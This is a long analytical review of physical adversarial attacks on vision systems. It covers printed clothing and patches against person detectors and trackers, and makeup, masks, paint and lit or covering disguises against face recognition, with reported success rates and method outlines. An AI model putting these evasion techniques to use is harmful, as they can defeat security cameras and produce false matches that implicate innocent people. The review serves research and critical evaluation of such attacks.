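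Full outfits have transferred better in physical tests. The clothes that Li and colleagues computed on Fast R-CNN worked in 78% of frames against the closely related Mask R-CNN and in 65% against Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer. They worked less often against SSD, an older and very different detector. The outfit that Zhou and colleagues computed on YOLOv3 worked in 84% of frames against YOLOv8, 81% against YOLOX, 70% against SSD and 63% against Deformable DETR. The most likely reason for the contrast with Bagley's result is that a full outfit leaves much less of the body unaltered for the other detector to recognise. But the 63% average for Deformable DETR has a standard deviation of 23 points, so the same clothes must have done far worse in some clips than in others.

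How well an attack transfers between two detectors also depends on which one it was computed on. In simulation with fixed poses, Li and colleagues found that clothes computed on Fast R-CNN fooled YOLOv3 half the time, while clothes computed on YOLOv3 fooled Fast R-CNN 23% of the time. Their widely quoted figure of 49.5% against YOLOv8 comes from the same simulation, not from a camera. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on ten detectors, also in simulation. A texture computed on YOLOv8 succeeded 97% of the time against FCOS, 76% against YOLOv5 and 63% against YOLO26, but they picked these examples out as relatively successful.

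### What printing costs

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much of a patch's effect is lost in printing. The tests used five objects, none of them a person: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The researchers used standard attack software to make patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They pasted the patches into photographs, then printed the same patches on an industrial machine and stuck them on the objects. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so printing removed about three quarters of the effect.

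Biton and colleagues blame the printer for changing the colours and the camera for adding noise. More than 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but 78% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. A count of altered pixels therefore gives little idea of how much an alteration matters.

Tests on people show smaller losses when the designers simulated cloth. The adversarial T-shirt lost around 10% compared with its digital results, and *3D Invisible Cloak* fell from 87% in digital tests to 77% on moving wearers. Zhou and colleagues restricted their clothes to colours that their printer could reproduce, and wearers went undetected in 86.2% of frames, compared with 94.7% in simulation. The share of clips with no detection at all fell much further, from 73.6% to 39.6%, because a single detected frame rules out a clip but hardly changes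 the average across frames.

The heat-activated shirt is an exception because it did better in physical tests than in digital tests on ordinary photographs. Pasted onto people in ordinary INRIA photographs, its patches succeeded 54% of the time against YOLOv3 and 38% against DETR, far below the 80% claimed for the real garment. (On infrared photographs, the digital rates were 80 to 89%.) The difference could be due to several choices by Long and colleagues, who made shirts only from the ten patches with the best digital results, let each patch cover up to 50 by 50 centimetres, and chose the scenes they filmed in. These choices don't make the physical result false, but they limit it to the patches and scenes selected.

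### How far away, and from which side

Yan and colleagues tested their printed patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film. The patch was 24 centimetres wide. At 9 metres, a print would have to be 144 centimetres wide to fill as much of the same camera's picture as the patch did at 1.5 metres. The team ran 20 trials at each distance from each of three angles, straight on and 30 degrees to either side. The patch worked best from straight ahead, and better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres.

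Wang and colleagues give a fuller picture of distance, though only in simulation. The table shows how often the detector missed the figure.

| Clothing | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile camouflage | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Thys patch | 1.4% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 21.7% | 28.1% |

The tile pattern remains effective up to 6 metres, then becomes less so. Random camouflage becomes more effective with distance because the detector misses more people, whatever they wear, when they are small in the picture. The tile pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrinks from 79 points at 3 metres to 29 points at 9 metres. The Thys patch is less effective than random camouflage at every distance, so its apparent improvement with distance is probably not due to its pattern.

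Camera height also matters. In the same simulations, the tile pattern fell only from 98.8% to 88.9% as the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees above the figure. The 2023 camouflage fell from 47.0% to 15.1%, slightly below random camouflage. Since operators often mount cameras high, a test at eye level can overstate how well a pattern works.

Bagley and colleagues used real cameras to test how distance and angle affect patches. To keep everything else constant, they stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory and showed each patch on a flat screen in front of them. They placed the camera 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side. The patches generally weakened with distance, but with large, unexplained spikes. They usually worked best from the front, although some still had an effect at extreme angles. When real people held the patches and moved around, the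 patches failed in most positions and rotations.

The heat-activated shirt had the longest range, hiding its wearer from the visible-light detector at up to 30 metres and within 35 degrees of straight on. Beyond 30 metres, only the infrared effect remained. This part of the study reports example scenes rather than a count of trials. Distances are also hard to compare across studies, because a zoom lens can make a person 30 metres away look as large as someone 5 metres from a wide-angle camera. The person's height in pixels would be a better measure, but these studies mostly report distance in metres.

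*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that confuses the tracker but leaves the person carrying it visible. The patch makes the detector draw a false box that overlaps the person's real one. The tracker may then give the person's identity number to the false box and a new number to the real one.

In physical tests, when a person carried such a patch on a 50-centimetre foam board, the tracker changed the identity assigned to them within 30 frames. Long and colleagues had computed the patches on one tracker, FairMOT, and tested them on another, ByteTrack, so the attack transferred between trackers. Plain white boards, plain black boards and boards with a photograph had no effect, which shows that not just any large square would work. A board with a patch, left standing in the scene, also changed the identity assigned to a pedestrian who walked behind it.

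But each of their three patches worked only within a band two to three metres deep. The nearest band started 0.8 metres from the camera, and the farthest ended at 4.1 metres. The angle generally had to stay within 15 degrees. Someone walking straight towards the camera at normal speed would cross such a band in about two seconds. That could be enough, since a tracker may keep a new number once it has assigned it. However, the extra box could inflate a people counter's total or draw a guard's attention.

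### Comparing the physical tests

The table lists the main physical tests. "Own" means a test on the detector the designers used to compute the pattern, and "other" means a black-box test on a different detector. A dash means there is no clear figure.

| Study | Pattern computed on | Black-box test | Wearers | Distance | Angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | – | – | – | – | Demonstration only |
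| *Adversarial T-shirt!* | YOLOv2, Faster R-CNN | No | More than one | Varied | Varied | 47% outdoors; 48–59% with new wearer and place |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | No | – | – | Varied | Up to 100% still, 77% moving |
| Li and colleagues | Fast R-CNN | Yes | Five people filmed | 1–5 m | Varied | Own 82%; other 65–78% on the two best |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Yes | – | From 3 m | All round | Own 86%; other 63–84%; 40% of clips with no detection |
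| Long and colleagues, heated shirt | Visible and infrared detectors | – | – | To 30 m | Within 35° | Above 80% |
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Yes | Six cut-outs, some real people | 2–9 m | To 45° | Own: lower scores, erratic; other: too weak to report |
| Yan and colleagues | Eight detectors, digitally | – | Volunteers | 0.5–1.5 m | To 30° | Best from the front |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten detectors, digitally | – | – | Varied | All round | Above 90% at most angles |
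| Long and colleagues, tracker patch | FairMOT | Yes | One or two at a time | 0.8–4.1 m | Generally within 15° | Identity changes, no overall rate |

These experiments are good at showing cause. If a detector misses a person in an adversarial shirt but detects the same person walking the same route in an ordinary one, the pattern is the obvious explanation. The T-shirt study used comparison garments for this purpose, Wang and colleagues used ordinary camouflage, and the tracker study used plain boards. Together, the studies leave little doubt that printed clothing can hide a moving person from some current detectors at a few metres.

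These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often a garment would work for someone else. Frames from one video resemble each other, so they do not count as separate trials. Li and colleagues took 100 frames from each of their test videos, so a rate of 94% in a classroom mostly describes one recording in one room. Zhou and colleagues also counted whole clips, which is sounder, but they had only 48, all showing the same clothing design. Even if the clips were independent, the 39.6% rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

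Bagley and colleagues complain that published work often presents isolated successes and seldom uses a measure that allows a fair comparison. Their cut-outs and screen solve part of that problem by showing every patch at the same size, in the same place and under the same light. The method can therefore rank patches fairly, but because nothing in it creases, fades or moves, only a test on cloth can establish whether a shirt hides its wearer.

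Unlike a member of the public, the researchers could also choose the camera, the detection threshold, the route and the detectors, whose software anyone can download.

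## Experiments with makeup, accessories and disguises against face recognition

Face recognition can fail even when the software has found the face and has a clear picture of it. A disguise only has to change the face's embedding enough to keep its similarity to the wearer's stored embedding below the alert threshold.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. In this example, a wanted woman's stored embedding is an arrow pointing at 0 degrees, and the system raises an alert when the cosine reaches 0.6. An ordinary picture of her gives an arrow at 30 degrees, so the cosine is 0.87 and the police get an alert. If makeup turns the arrow to 70 degrees, the cosine falls to 0.34 and they get none. But if the watchlist also contains a stranger whose arrow points at 100 degrees, the woman's arrow is now only 30 degrees from the stranger's, and the system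 raises an alert for the wrong person. Embeddings with hundreds of numbers leave much more room between people, which makes such false matches rarer, but the risk grows with the number of faces on the list.

To design a pattern for the face, a program usually minimises the cosine similarity between the embedding of the disguised face and those of ordinary pictures of the same person. The rest of the method is much the same as for person detectors.

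### From printed glasses to 3D-printed faces

The first well-known attack of this kind used glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents each and stuck them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6% of the face image. Three of the researchers wore them in white-box tests against two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143.

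Each wearer tried to dodge both networks. Five of the six attempts succeeded in 97 to 100% of photographs. The sixth failed in every photograph at first, probably because the wearer was the only person with glasses in that network's training pictures, so wearing any glasses made the network more likely to identify him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80%.

Impersonation was less reliable. The researchers gave each wearer a random target for each network, and four of the six attempts succeeded in 88 to 100% of photographs. The other two succeeded in only 16%, and in none when a match required a minimum confidence score. The conditions also made the attack easier, because the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression.

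In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tried to design a disguise that a guard wouldn't notice, and tested it as a black-box attack. Their program marked the parts of a person's face that most influenced the FaceNet model. The researchers added everyday makeup to those parts with a virtual makeup tool, repeating the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the real face.

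Twenty people walked down a corridor three times each, past two cameras connected to a different model, ArcFace. When they wore no makeup, the system recognised them in 47.6% of the frames in which it found a face. This fell to 33.7% with random makeup and 1.2% with the computed makeup. Although the system waited for seven frames before raising an alert, it identified every participant without makeup. The random makeup was slightly more colourful on average than the computed makeup, so the amount of makeup doesn't explain why the computed makeup worked better.

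This is a striking result for a black-box attack, though each person walked only once per condition and all were aged 20 to 28. The researchers measured how colourful the makeup was, but not whether observers noticed it. Guetta told the magazine Communications of the ACM that such makeup may not become common because a natural look is hard to achieve. In the same article, the computer scientist Erik Learned-Miller said a person's hair might still reveal who they are.

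COVID-19 then made it normal to cover half the face. In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi and colleagues printed face masks with a pattern designed to work for any wearer, and tested them on 15 men and 15 women. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the face recognition model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 5.7% with a paper mask and 4.6% with a fabric one.

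Flat prints work less well against commercial products, many of which check that the camera is looking at a live face and not a picture or mask. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes a way around these checks, called AT3D. The researchers 3D-printed textured pieces shaped to fit the face and stuck them on. Their program designed the pieces by adjusting a small set of numbers that describe the shape and look of human faces, rather than every point on the surface. This made the search for a design faster and the pieces better at fooling face recognition models that had not been used to design them.

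AT3D was tested on three commercial recognition services, four services that detect fake faces, two phones and two access control systems, and reportedly exposed weaknesses in several of them. Phones and door locks compare a cooperative person with one or a few stored faces at close range, so success against them is weak evidence that AT3D would work against a street camera. The pieces also have to be 3D-printed and fit precisely.

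### A forehead patch made from scores alone

Guetta's group had access to the inner workings of its surrogate model, but Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used only the similarity scores that a model returned for pairs of photographs. Their method, GaP, starts with a blank rectangle on the forehead. The program tries 32 random grey blobs, keeps the one that most reduces the person's similarity to their own photographs, and then tries 32 more. It mirrors the pattern from left to right, which halves the area to search and gave better results.

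The researchers say the method needs about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, though elsewhere in the paper they give a budget of roughly 20,000. At ten queries a second, the default limit they cite for paying users of Microsoft's face service, 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes. But passers-by cannot query a police force's system, so they would still depend on transfer from another model.

In digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs, the patch pushed 80.7% of same-person pairs below ArcFace's threshold for a match. The figure was 86.4% on FaceNet, which the program had never queried. Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99%.

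It's odd for an attack to work better on an unseen model than on the one it was computed on. The most likely reason is that FaceNet is easier to fool. When the researchers replaced the patch in the photographs with a piece of someone else's forehead, they fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time and ArcFace only 5.7%. They report no physical results for bare foreheads or plain patches, so the pattern may not have caused some of FaceNet's errors on video. Kaznacheev and colleagues also acknowledge that human observers would probably notice the patch.

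### Painted stripes and chevrons

A printed patch has to match the computed pattern closely, but face paint is never exact. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for patterns that would work on any face and were simple enough to paint by hand. They considered only stripes and chevrons, defined by their width, angle and colours. Using photographs of 1,680 people, a program adjusted these values to lower the similarity between pictures of the same person.

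They computed patterns on four models and first tested the patterns by blending them into photographs. A chevron computed on FaceNet with a fixed colour palette cut that model's accuracy to 3.7%, but the other three models still scored 71 to 83%. FaceNet was also by far the easiest to fool with patterns computed on other models.

Results were mixed against TransFace, the only transformer among the four models. With a limited palette, the chevron computed on TransFace itself left its accuracy at 95.7%, while the one computed on FaceNet lowered it to 70.8%. With free choice of colour, the TransFace chevron lowered it to 46.6% and the FaceNet chevron to 36.4%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a mediocre pattern, which would explain why the pattern computed on a model is not always the best one against it.

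To get more realistic pictures without painting hundreds of people, the researchers had ChatGPT's image generator apply eight patterns to photographs. They then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers: a random one, a set of stripes, and a free-colour chevron computed on TransFace. Painting took five to ten minutes. They took 1,120 photographs with the head in five positions and at two distances, and photographed people who normally wear glasses both with and without them.

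The table shows how often each model correctly matched photographs of the same person. The last column is for the same chevron in the generated pictures.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Chevron | Chevron, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first training set | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| FaceNet, second training set | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
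| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 36.5% |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (SFace) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% | 4.1% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 48.7% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 44.2% |
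| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

The patterns were much less effective on real faces than in the generated pictures. The chevron reduced average accuracy to 26.2% in the generated pictures, but only to 80.2% on real faces. The stripes were slightly less effective than the chevron on real faces, reducing accuracy to 82.8%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that the simulation is still useful because it generally ranks patterns and models correctly. It ranked the three painted patterns correctly, but not all the models. For example, IResNet100 was the third easiest model to fool in the generated pictures but the second hardest on real faces.

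The physical effect was weak partly because the test was easy for the software. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set each model's threshold that day using unpainted pictures of the same volunteers. The paint lowered the similarity scores noticeably, but often not enough to fall below the threshold. Several volunteers said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, perhaps because phones use stricter thresholds. A search through millions of faces also needs a strict threshold to limit false matches, so the paint might work better there, but the researchers didn't test this.

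The results also bear on whether models share weaknesses because of similar designs or similar training data. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, found that knowing a model's design helped black-box attacks much more than knowing its training data. The painted-face results are loosely consistent with this. The two versions of FaceNet were trained on different photographs but lost similar amounts of accuracy, while IResNet18, IResNet50, IResNet100 and TransFace were all trained on the same collection and scored anywhere from 80 to 97%. But a test of one chevron on 20 people is too small to settle the question, and for one kind of attack, the deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues tested suggested that training data mattered more.

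An attack that works on one system may fail on another with the same recognition model, because their face detectors can crop the picture differently before recognition. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) made faint digital changes to photographs and attacked the same ArcFace model with different face detectors. When the attack and the system used the same detector, nearly every attack succeeded. For one mismatched pair of detectors, success fell to 22%. Swapping the roles of that pair gave 95%, so some mismatches hardly matter. Paint and masks change the face much more than these faint alterations, so they may depend less on an exact crop.

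### Disguises from a design workshop

Petrelli and colleagues approached the problem without computing any patterns. They asked six product designers what they would wear if they didn't want a camera to recognise them, and in two hours the designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers narrowed these to 50, tried most of them as quick mock-ups on themselves, and found 19 that fooled every software setting they used. From these they developed seven disguises:

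- three snoods, which are tubes of fabric pulled up over the face, made from tights and printed with lines, blobs or crosses
- dusty safety goggles
- glasses that shine light at the camera
- a "halo" hat that floods the face with white light
- a "rainbow" hat that shines moving coloured lights on the face.

The mock-ups suggested that the eyes and the bridge of the nose matter most. Every disguise that worked hid them, while masks and false features that left them visible failed. Similarly, Kaznacheev and colleagues found that most of their patch's effect came from the part just above the eyebrows.

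In a first trial, 14 people walked through a corridor, a hall with a high camera, and a gate with a camera at face level. At the gate, both models recognised everyone without a disguise. In the corridor and the hall, one of the two models scored 70% or less even without disguises. The researchers therefore ran the main experiment at the gate, where faces are hardest to disguise. Street cameras often look down from a height, so the gate results probably understate how well these disguises would work against them.

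Thirty-nine people took part in the main experiment. The researchers grouped them as white (22 people, from Europe and the Middle East), brown (nine, from India) and black (eight, from Nigeria). Each participant walked to the gate in 11 conditions, including the hats and glasses with their lights off. The researchers ran the videos through 54 combinations of open-source face detector, recognition model and distance measure. For each video, the software compared every face it found with one photograph of each participant and chose the participant it matched most often.

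In January 2024 they ran the same videos through three newer models. The table gives the accuracy of the best combination for each condition, first for the original test and then for the rerun.

| Condition | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Halo hat, off | 82% → 91% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Halo hat, on | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
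| Glasses, off | 73% → 86% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 100% |
| Glasses, on | 59% → 73% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
| Rainbow hat, off | 64% → 100% | 78% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
| Rainbow hat, on | 68% → 76% | 89% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Snood, crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood, blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood, lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |

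In the original test, the snoods and goggles worked best in all three groups. For white participants, accuracy fell from 100% to 18% with the lined snood. These figures overstate the software's accuracy in practice, because they use the best combination for each disguise, whereas an operator has to choose one for all of them. Many combinations recognised nobody under some of the snoods.

The accuracy figures also seem to leave out videos in which the software found no face, since Petrelli and colleagues define accuracy as the share of predictions that were correct. For white participants in the blob snood, the best combination found six faces across all the videos, compared with 391 when the same people wore no disguise. Its 33% accuracy therefore represents two people at most. With the lined snood, the best combination found 42 faces. Much of the snoods' effect in these cases came from preventing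 face detection, before the software could compare any embeddings.

Differences between the groups are hard to interpret because the groups were small and differed in age. One person accounts for 11 percentage points in a group of nine and 12.5 in a group of eight, so the original scores of 89% and 88% without a disguise mean that the software missed one person in each group. The black and brown participants were all students, while the white participants were aged up to 76.

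The clearest difference was with the halo hat, whose light lowered accuracy from 82% to 55% for white participants, probably because the glare washed out the nose and the outline of the face. For black participants, the software found more faces with the light on, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 75%. The light therefore seems to have helped these wearers avoid recognition, though only slightly, whereas Petrelli and colleagues write that it made them easier to recognise. The rainbow hat's lights raised accuracy in all three groups, but only by about one person in each.

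### Newer models and longer lists

The rerun used the same videos, so only the software can explain the improvement. Accuracy for white participants under the lined snood rose from 18% to 76%, and under the snood with crosses it doubled to 95%. The best of the newer models, QMagFace, takes picture quality into account when it compares faces, which probably helped with partly hidden ones. Two disguises remained effective against the newer models. On white participants, the lit halo hat worked better against them than against the older models, and the goggles still kept them from recognizing most black participants.

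With only 39 people to choose from, however, a few visible features may be enough to pick the right one. Petrelli and colleagues therefore enlarged the database to 3,000 people by adding photographs from LFW. This time they used a single combination based on QMagFace, which makes the test more realistic in a second way. For white participants, the results were:

| Condition | 39 people in database | 3,000 people in database |
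|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100% | 95% |
| Snood, crosses | 95% | 68% |
| Snood, blobs | 71% | 30% |
| Snood, lines | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 50% | 24% |
| Halo hat, on | 32% | 24% |

The larger database hardly affected recognition of bare faces, but it removed most of the newer model's advantage over the snoods. With the goggles, accuracy also fell in the other groups, from 67% to 11% for brown participants and from 38% to 12% for black participants. The lined snood was less consistent, as brown participants were still recognised in it 75% of the time, compared with 20% for white participants.

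The software may have improved even though the result of 20% is close to the 18% from the original test, because the older models had only 39 people to choose from and would probably have done worse with 3,000. The comparison shows that a disguise that fails against a short list can still work against a long one. Petrelli and colleagues didn't test commercial systems, which they expect to perform better, because they wanted to protect the volunteers' privacy.

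### Matches to the wrong person

The software often misidentified disguised participants as someone else, so evading recognition doesn't necessarily make a person anonymous. Some participants' names came up far more than others. In the original test, the software misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man 55 times when they were undisguised and about 950 times when they wore disguises. The second number appears to cover all ten disguised conditions, which would average about 95 per condition, or around 70% more than without disguises.

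The newer models made fewer such errors for white and black participants, but the errors were still concentrated on a few people. The participant they named wrongly most often was now an Indian woman. So who gets the false matches depends on the software as well as the face, and an operator who replaces a model may move the problem to someone else.

A live police system should produce fewer false names than this experiment did, because it raises an alert only when a match passes a strict threshold. Petrelli and colleagues accepted whichever name came up most often in a video, even if it led by a single frame. A police system can still produce more false alerts as its watchlist grows. In a 2023 evaluation of British police software that they cite, the rate rose from one in 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people to one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Those passers-by were not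 trying to fool the system, so the evaluation doesn't show how many false alerts disguises would add.

A false match can harm both the wearer and the person they are mistaken for. Officers may stop the wearer because the system has matched them to a wanted person, which is the attention the disguise was meant to avoid. If the police search recorded footage later, the person wrongly identified may become a suspect. Officers can catch many of these errors by comparing the two pictures, but a snood or mask also leaves them less of the face to compare.

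### Pattern or covering?

Anything that hides part of a face removes information, so the effect of a computed pattern should be measured against that of a plain covering. Three of the studies included a comparison that separates the two effects. The table shows how often the software still recognised the person.

| Test | Bare face | Same kind of covering, not computed | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
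| Guetta and colleagues: makeup, ArcFace, filmed | 47.6% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues: paint, ten models, photographed | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues: patch, ArcFace, digital | – | 97.7% (grey), 94.3% (another forehead) | 19.3% |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues: patch, FaceNet, digital | – | 84.1% (grey), 31.8% (another forehead) | 13.6% |

Computing the design made the disguise more effective in all three studies. It accounts for about 32 of the 46 points by which Guetta's makeup lowered recognition, and about 15 of the 19 points for the painted chevron. Against FaceNet, though, the computed patch did only 18 points better than a piece of someone else's forehead, so a crude change can produce most of the effect on a model that is easily fooled.

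The printed glasses lack this kind of control because Sharif and colleagues compared them with bare faces. Their impersonation results are still good evidence that the printed pattern matters. One pair of frames made a network misidentify the wearer in every photograph as the same celebrity, who had been chosen at random from 143 people. Plain frames might cause errors, but they would be very unlikely to produce a match with a preselected target so consistently.

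Petrelli and colleagues separated the effect of their lights from that of the glasses, but not the effect of their snoods' prints from that of the fabric. Wearing the glasses with the light off lowered accuracy for white participants from 100% to 73%, and switching the light on lowered it further to 59%, so the glasses themselves caused most of the drop. No one wore an unprinted snood, but the three printed ones were made of the same fabric, and a statistical analysis using one fixed combination of software found that the lines hindered recognition much more than the crosses did. The design of the print must therefore matter to some extent, even though no one used a model to compute it. The analysis seems to count every face in every frame as a separate observation, so the difference is less certain than its narrow margins of error suggest.

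The mock-ups also included a mask printed with a false nose and mouth, which failed, although Zolfi and colleagues had succeeded with a mask covering the same part of the face. Petrelli and colleagues infer that the computed pattern made the difference, rather than the mask itself. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

For someone who just wants to avoid recognition, an opaque cover over the eyes and nose has the advantage of hiding the same information from every model. Even a better pattern would have to exploit a weakness in the particular model behind the camera. The painted chevron, for example, left one model at 49% accuracy and another at 97%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity, and they present their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

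## Tests on cameras in use and on garments for sale

Researchers in the laboratory studies chose the detector, the camera and the route, whereas people who buy an adversarial shirt choose none of these and rarely know what software the cameras they pass use. A few tests come closer to the buyers' situation because they used cameras in service or garments for sale, but they were much smaller than the laboratory experiments, and most of the testers were selling something.

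### Thirty-one million simulated tests

The largest project of this kind is noRecognition, run by Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City. He ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse several models at once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He presented the project in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Unusually, Swearingen has also talked about designs that failed. According to the blogger rawveg's *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), which draws on a report in Dark Reading, these included shirts printed with text or with dozens of human faces, while dense geometric noise worked better.

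The 11 models tested were five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models, according to *DarkCogswell*, the amateur-radio site hamradio.my's summary of the project's research page. In the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, Swearingen explained why person detection and face recognition are different problems, so a pattern's success at one is no evidence about the other. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model separately but was still looking for one pattern that works across many, so the tests don't show that one shirt fools all 11.

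One of the person detectors reportedly came from the firmware of a camera in use. It is probably the model file that, according to rawveg, Swearingen took from the cameras of Flock Safety, a company whose number-plate readers are installed in thousands of American communities. With that file, he could compute patterns directly against the detector instead of relying on patterns computed against a surrogate model to transfer to it. The pattern would still have to work when printed, in motion and seen through the camera's lens.

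Clothing that covered the whole body hid the wearer from this model in 148 of 240 simulated trials (61.7%), according to hamradio.my. That result is second-hand, so it deserves less trust than one from a published paper. The site gives a rate of 90% against the ordinary open-source YOLOv5. If this gap is typical, designers who test only on open-source YOLO will overestimate how well their clothes work against a commercial camera built on it.

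Picking the best of many patterns can also inflate a score. If 1,000 patterns each have a 50% chance of hiding a figure, and each gets 240 independent trials, the best will probably score about 60% by luck, close to the reported result. Swearingen's project reduces this problem by scoring patterns on people it didn't use to compute them, but this fully works only if it also didn't use those people to choose the best pattern.

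### The black garment

A garment can hide someone from a detector just by covering them. To measure this effect, noRecognition compares each patterned garment with a solid black one that covers the same parts of the body. It subtracts the black garment's success rate against the detector from the patterned garment's, and credits the pattern only with the difference. In an example from hamradio.my, the patterned garment succeeds in 65% of trials and the black one in 10%, so the pattern is credited with 55 percentage points.

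This is a better control than most of the laboratory studies used, but when *B* is high, the pattern can add little. If the black garment already hid the figure 90% of the time, a perfect pattern would gain only ten percentage points. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out images in which a plain grey patch was enough to hide the person. If the trials in the earlier example were counted this way, the pattern would succeed in 55 of every 90 that remained, or 61%, as long as it also worked wherever the black garment did.

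Comparison with a black garment also can't show whether the pattern had to be computed. In the thermal-image study, a random pattern produced nearly half the optimised pattern's escape rate, which a comparison with plain clothing alone would not have shown. Testing a third garment, with random noise in the same colours, would separate the effect of optimising the pattern from the effect of having any pattern at all.

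The 61.7% has no matching score for a black garment, so the pattern's own effect is unknown. The pattern would have added about 52 points if black clothing hid the figure in 10% of those trials, but only about 22 if it hid the figure in 40%.

### A wrapped car and a live camera

All these figures come from simulation. In June 2026, testing printed fabric on physical cameras was still a goal of the project, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). Swearingen then offered T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters on Kickstarter, and said the money would pay for fabric, cameras and computing. By 4 September, rawveg reports, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 towards a target of $5,000, many of them probably paying for tests that had not yet been done.

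In the project's first public test, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, according to TechSpot. The camera was live and recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to the security company Bitdefender. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test proved the pattern worked, though the wheels had been a challenge.

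This result is stronger evidence than another simulation would be, because the test used a real lens and a type of camera that American police use every day. The result wasn't certain in advance, since printing had removed about three quarters of the patches' effect when Biton and colleagues stuck printed patches on a car and four other objects.

However, the test is weak evidence about clothing, because a car wrap is much easier to print on than a shirt. The wrap is stiff, covers several square metres and doesn't crease when the car moves. Even for cars, a single miss could have another cause, such as speed, glare or an awkward angle. A convincing test would require driving the same car past the same camera many times with the pattern, with a plain wrap and with no wrap.

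### A shirt for Kottbusser Tor

In August 2026, the German authorities began testing AI-supported cameras around Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin. The system looks for dangerous situations and behaviour and doesn't identify faces, according to MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's Digital Camouflage Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026). The artist Simon Weckert responded with a brightly coloured shirt called Digital Camouflage, a project he had already started in 2025, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*.

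In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained his shirt's pattern with the open-source code that Hu and colleagues released for their repeating texture. When other groups re-tested that texture in simulation, its success varied widely with the detector and the scene. Weckert's shirt has a new pattern made by the same method, so its results could vary just as much.

A reporter tried the shirt for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. He stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he moved it away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

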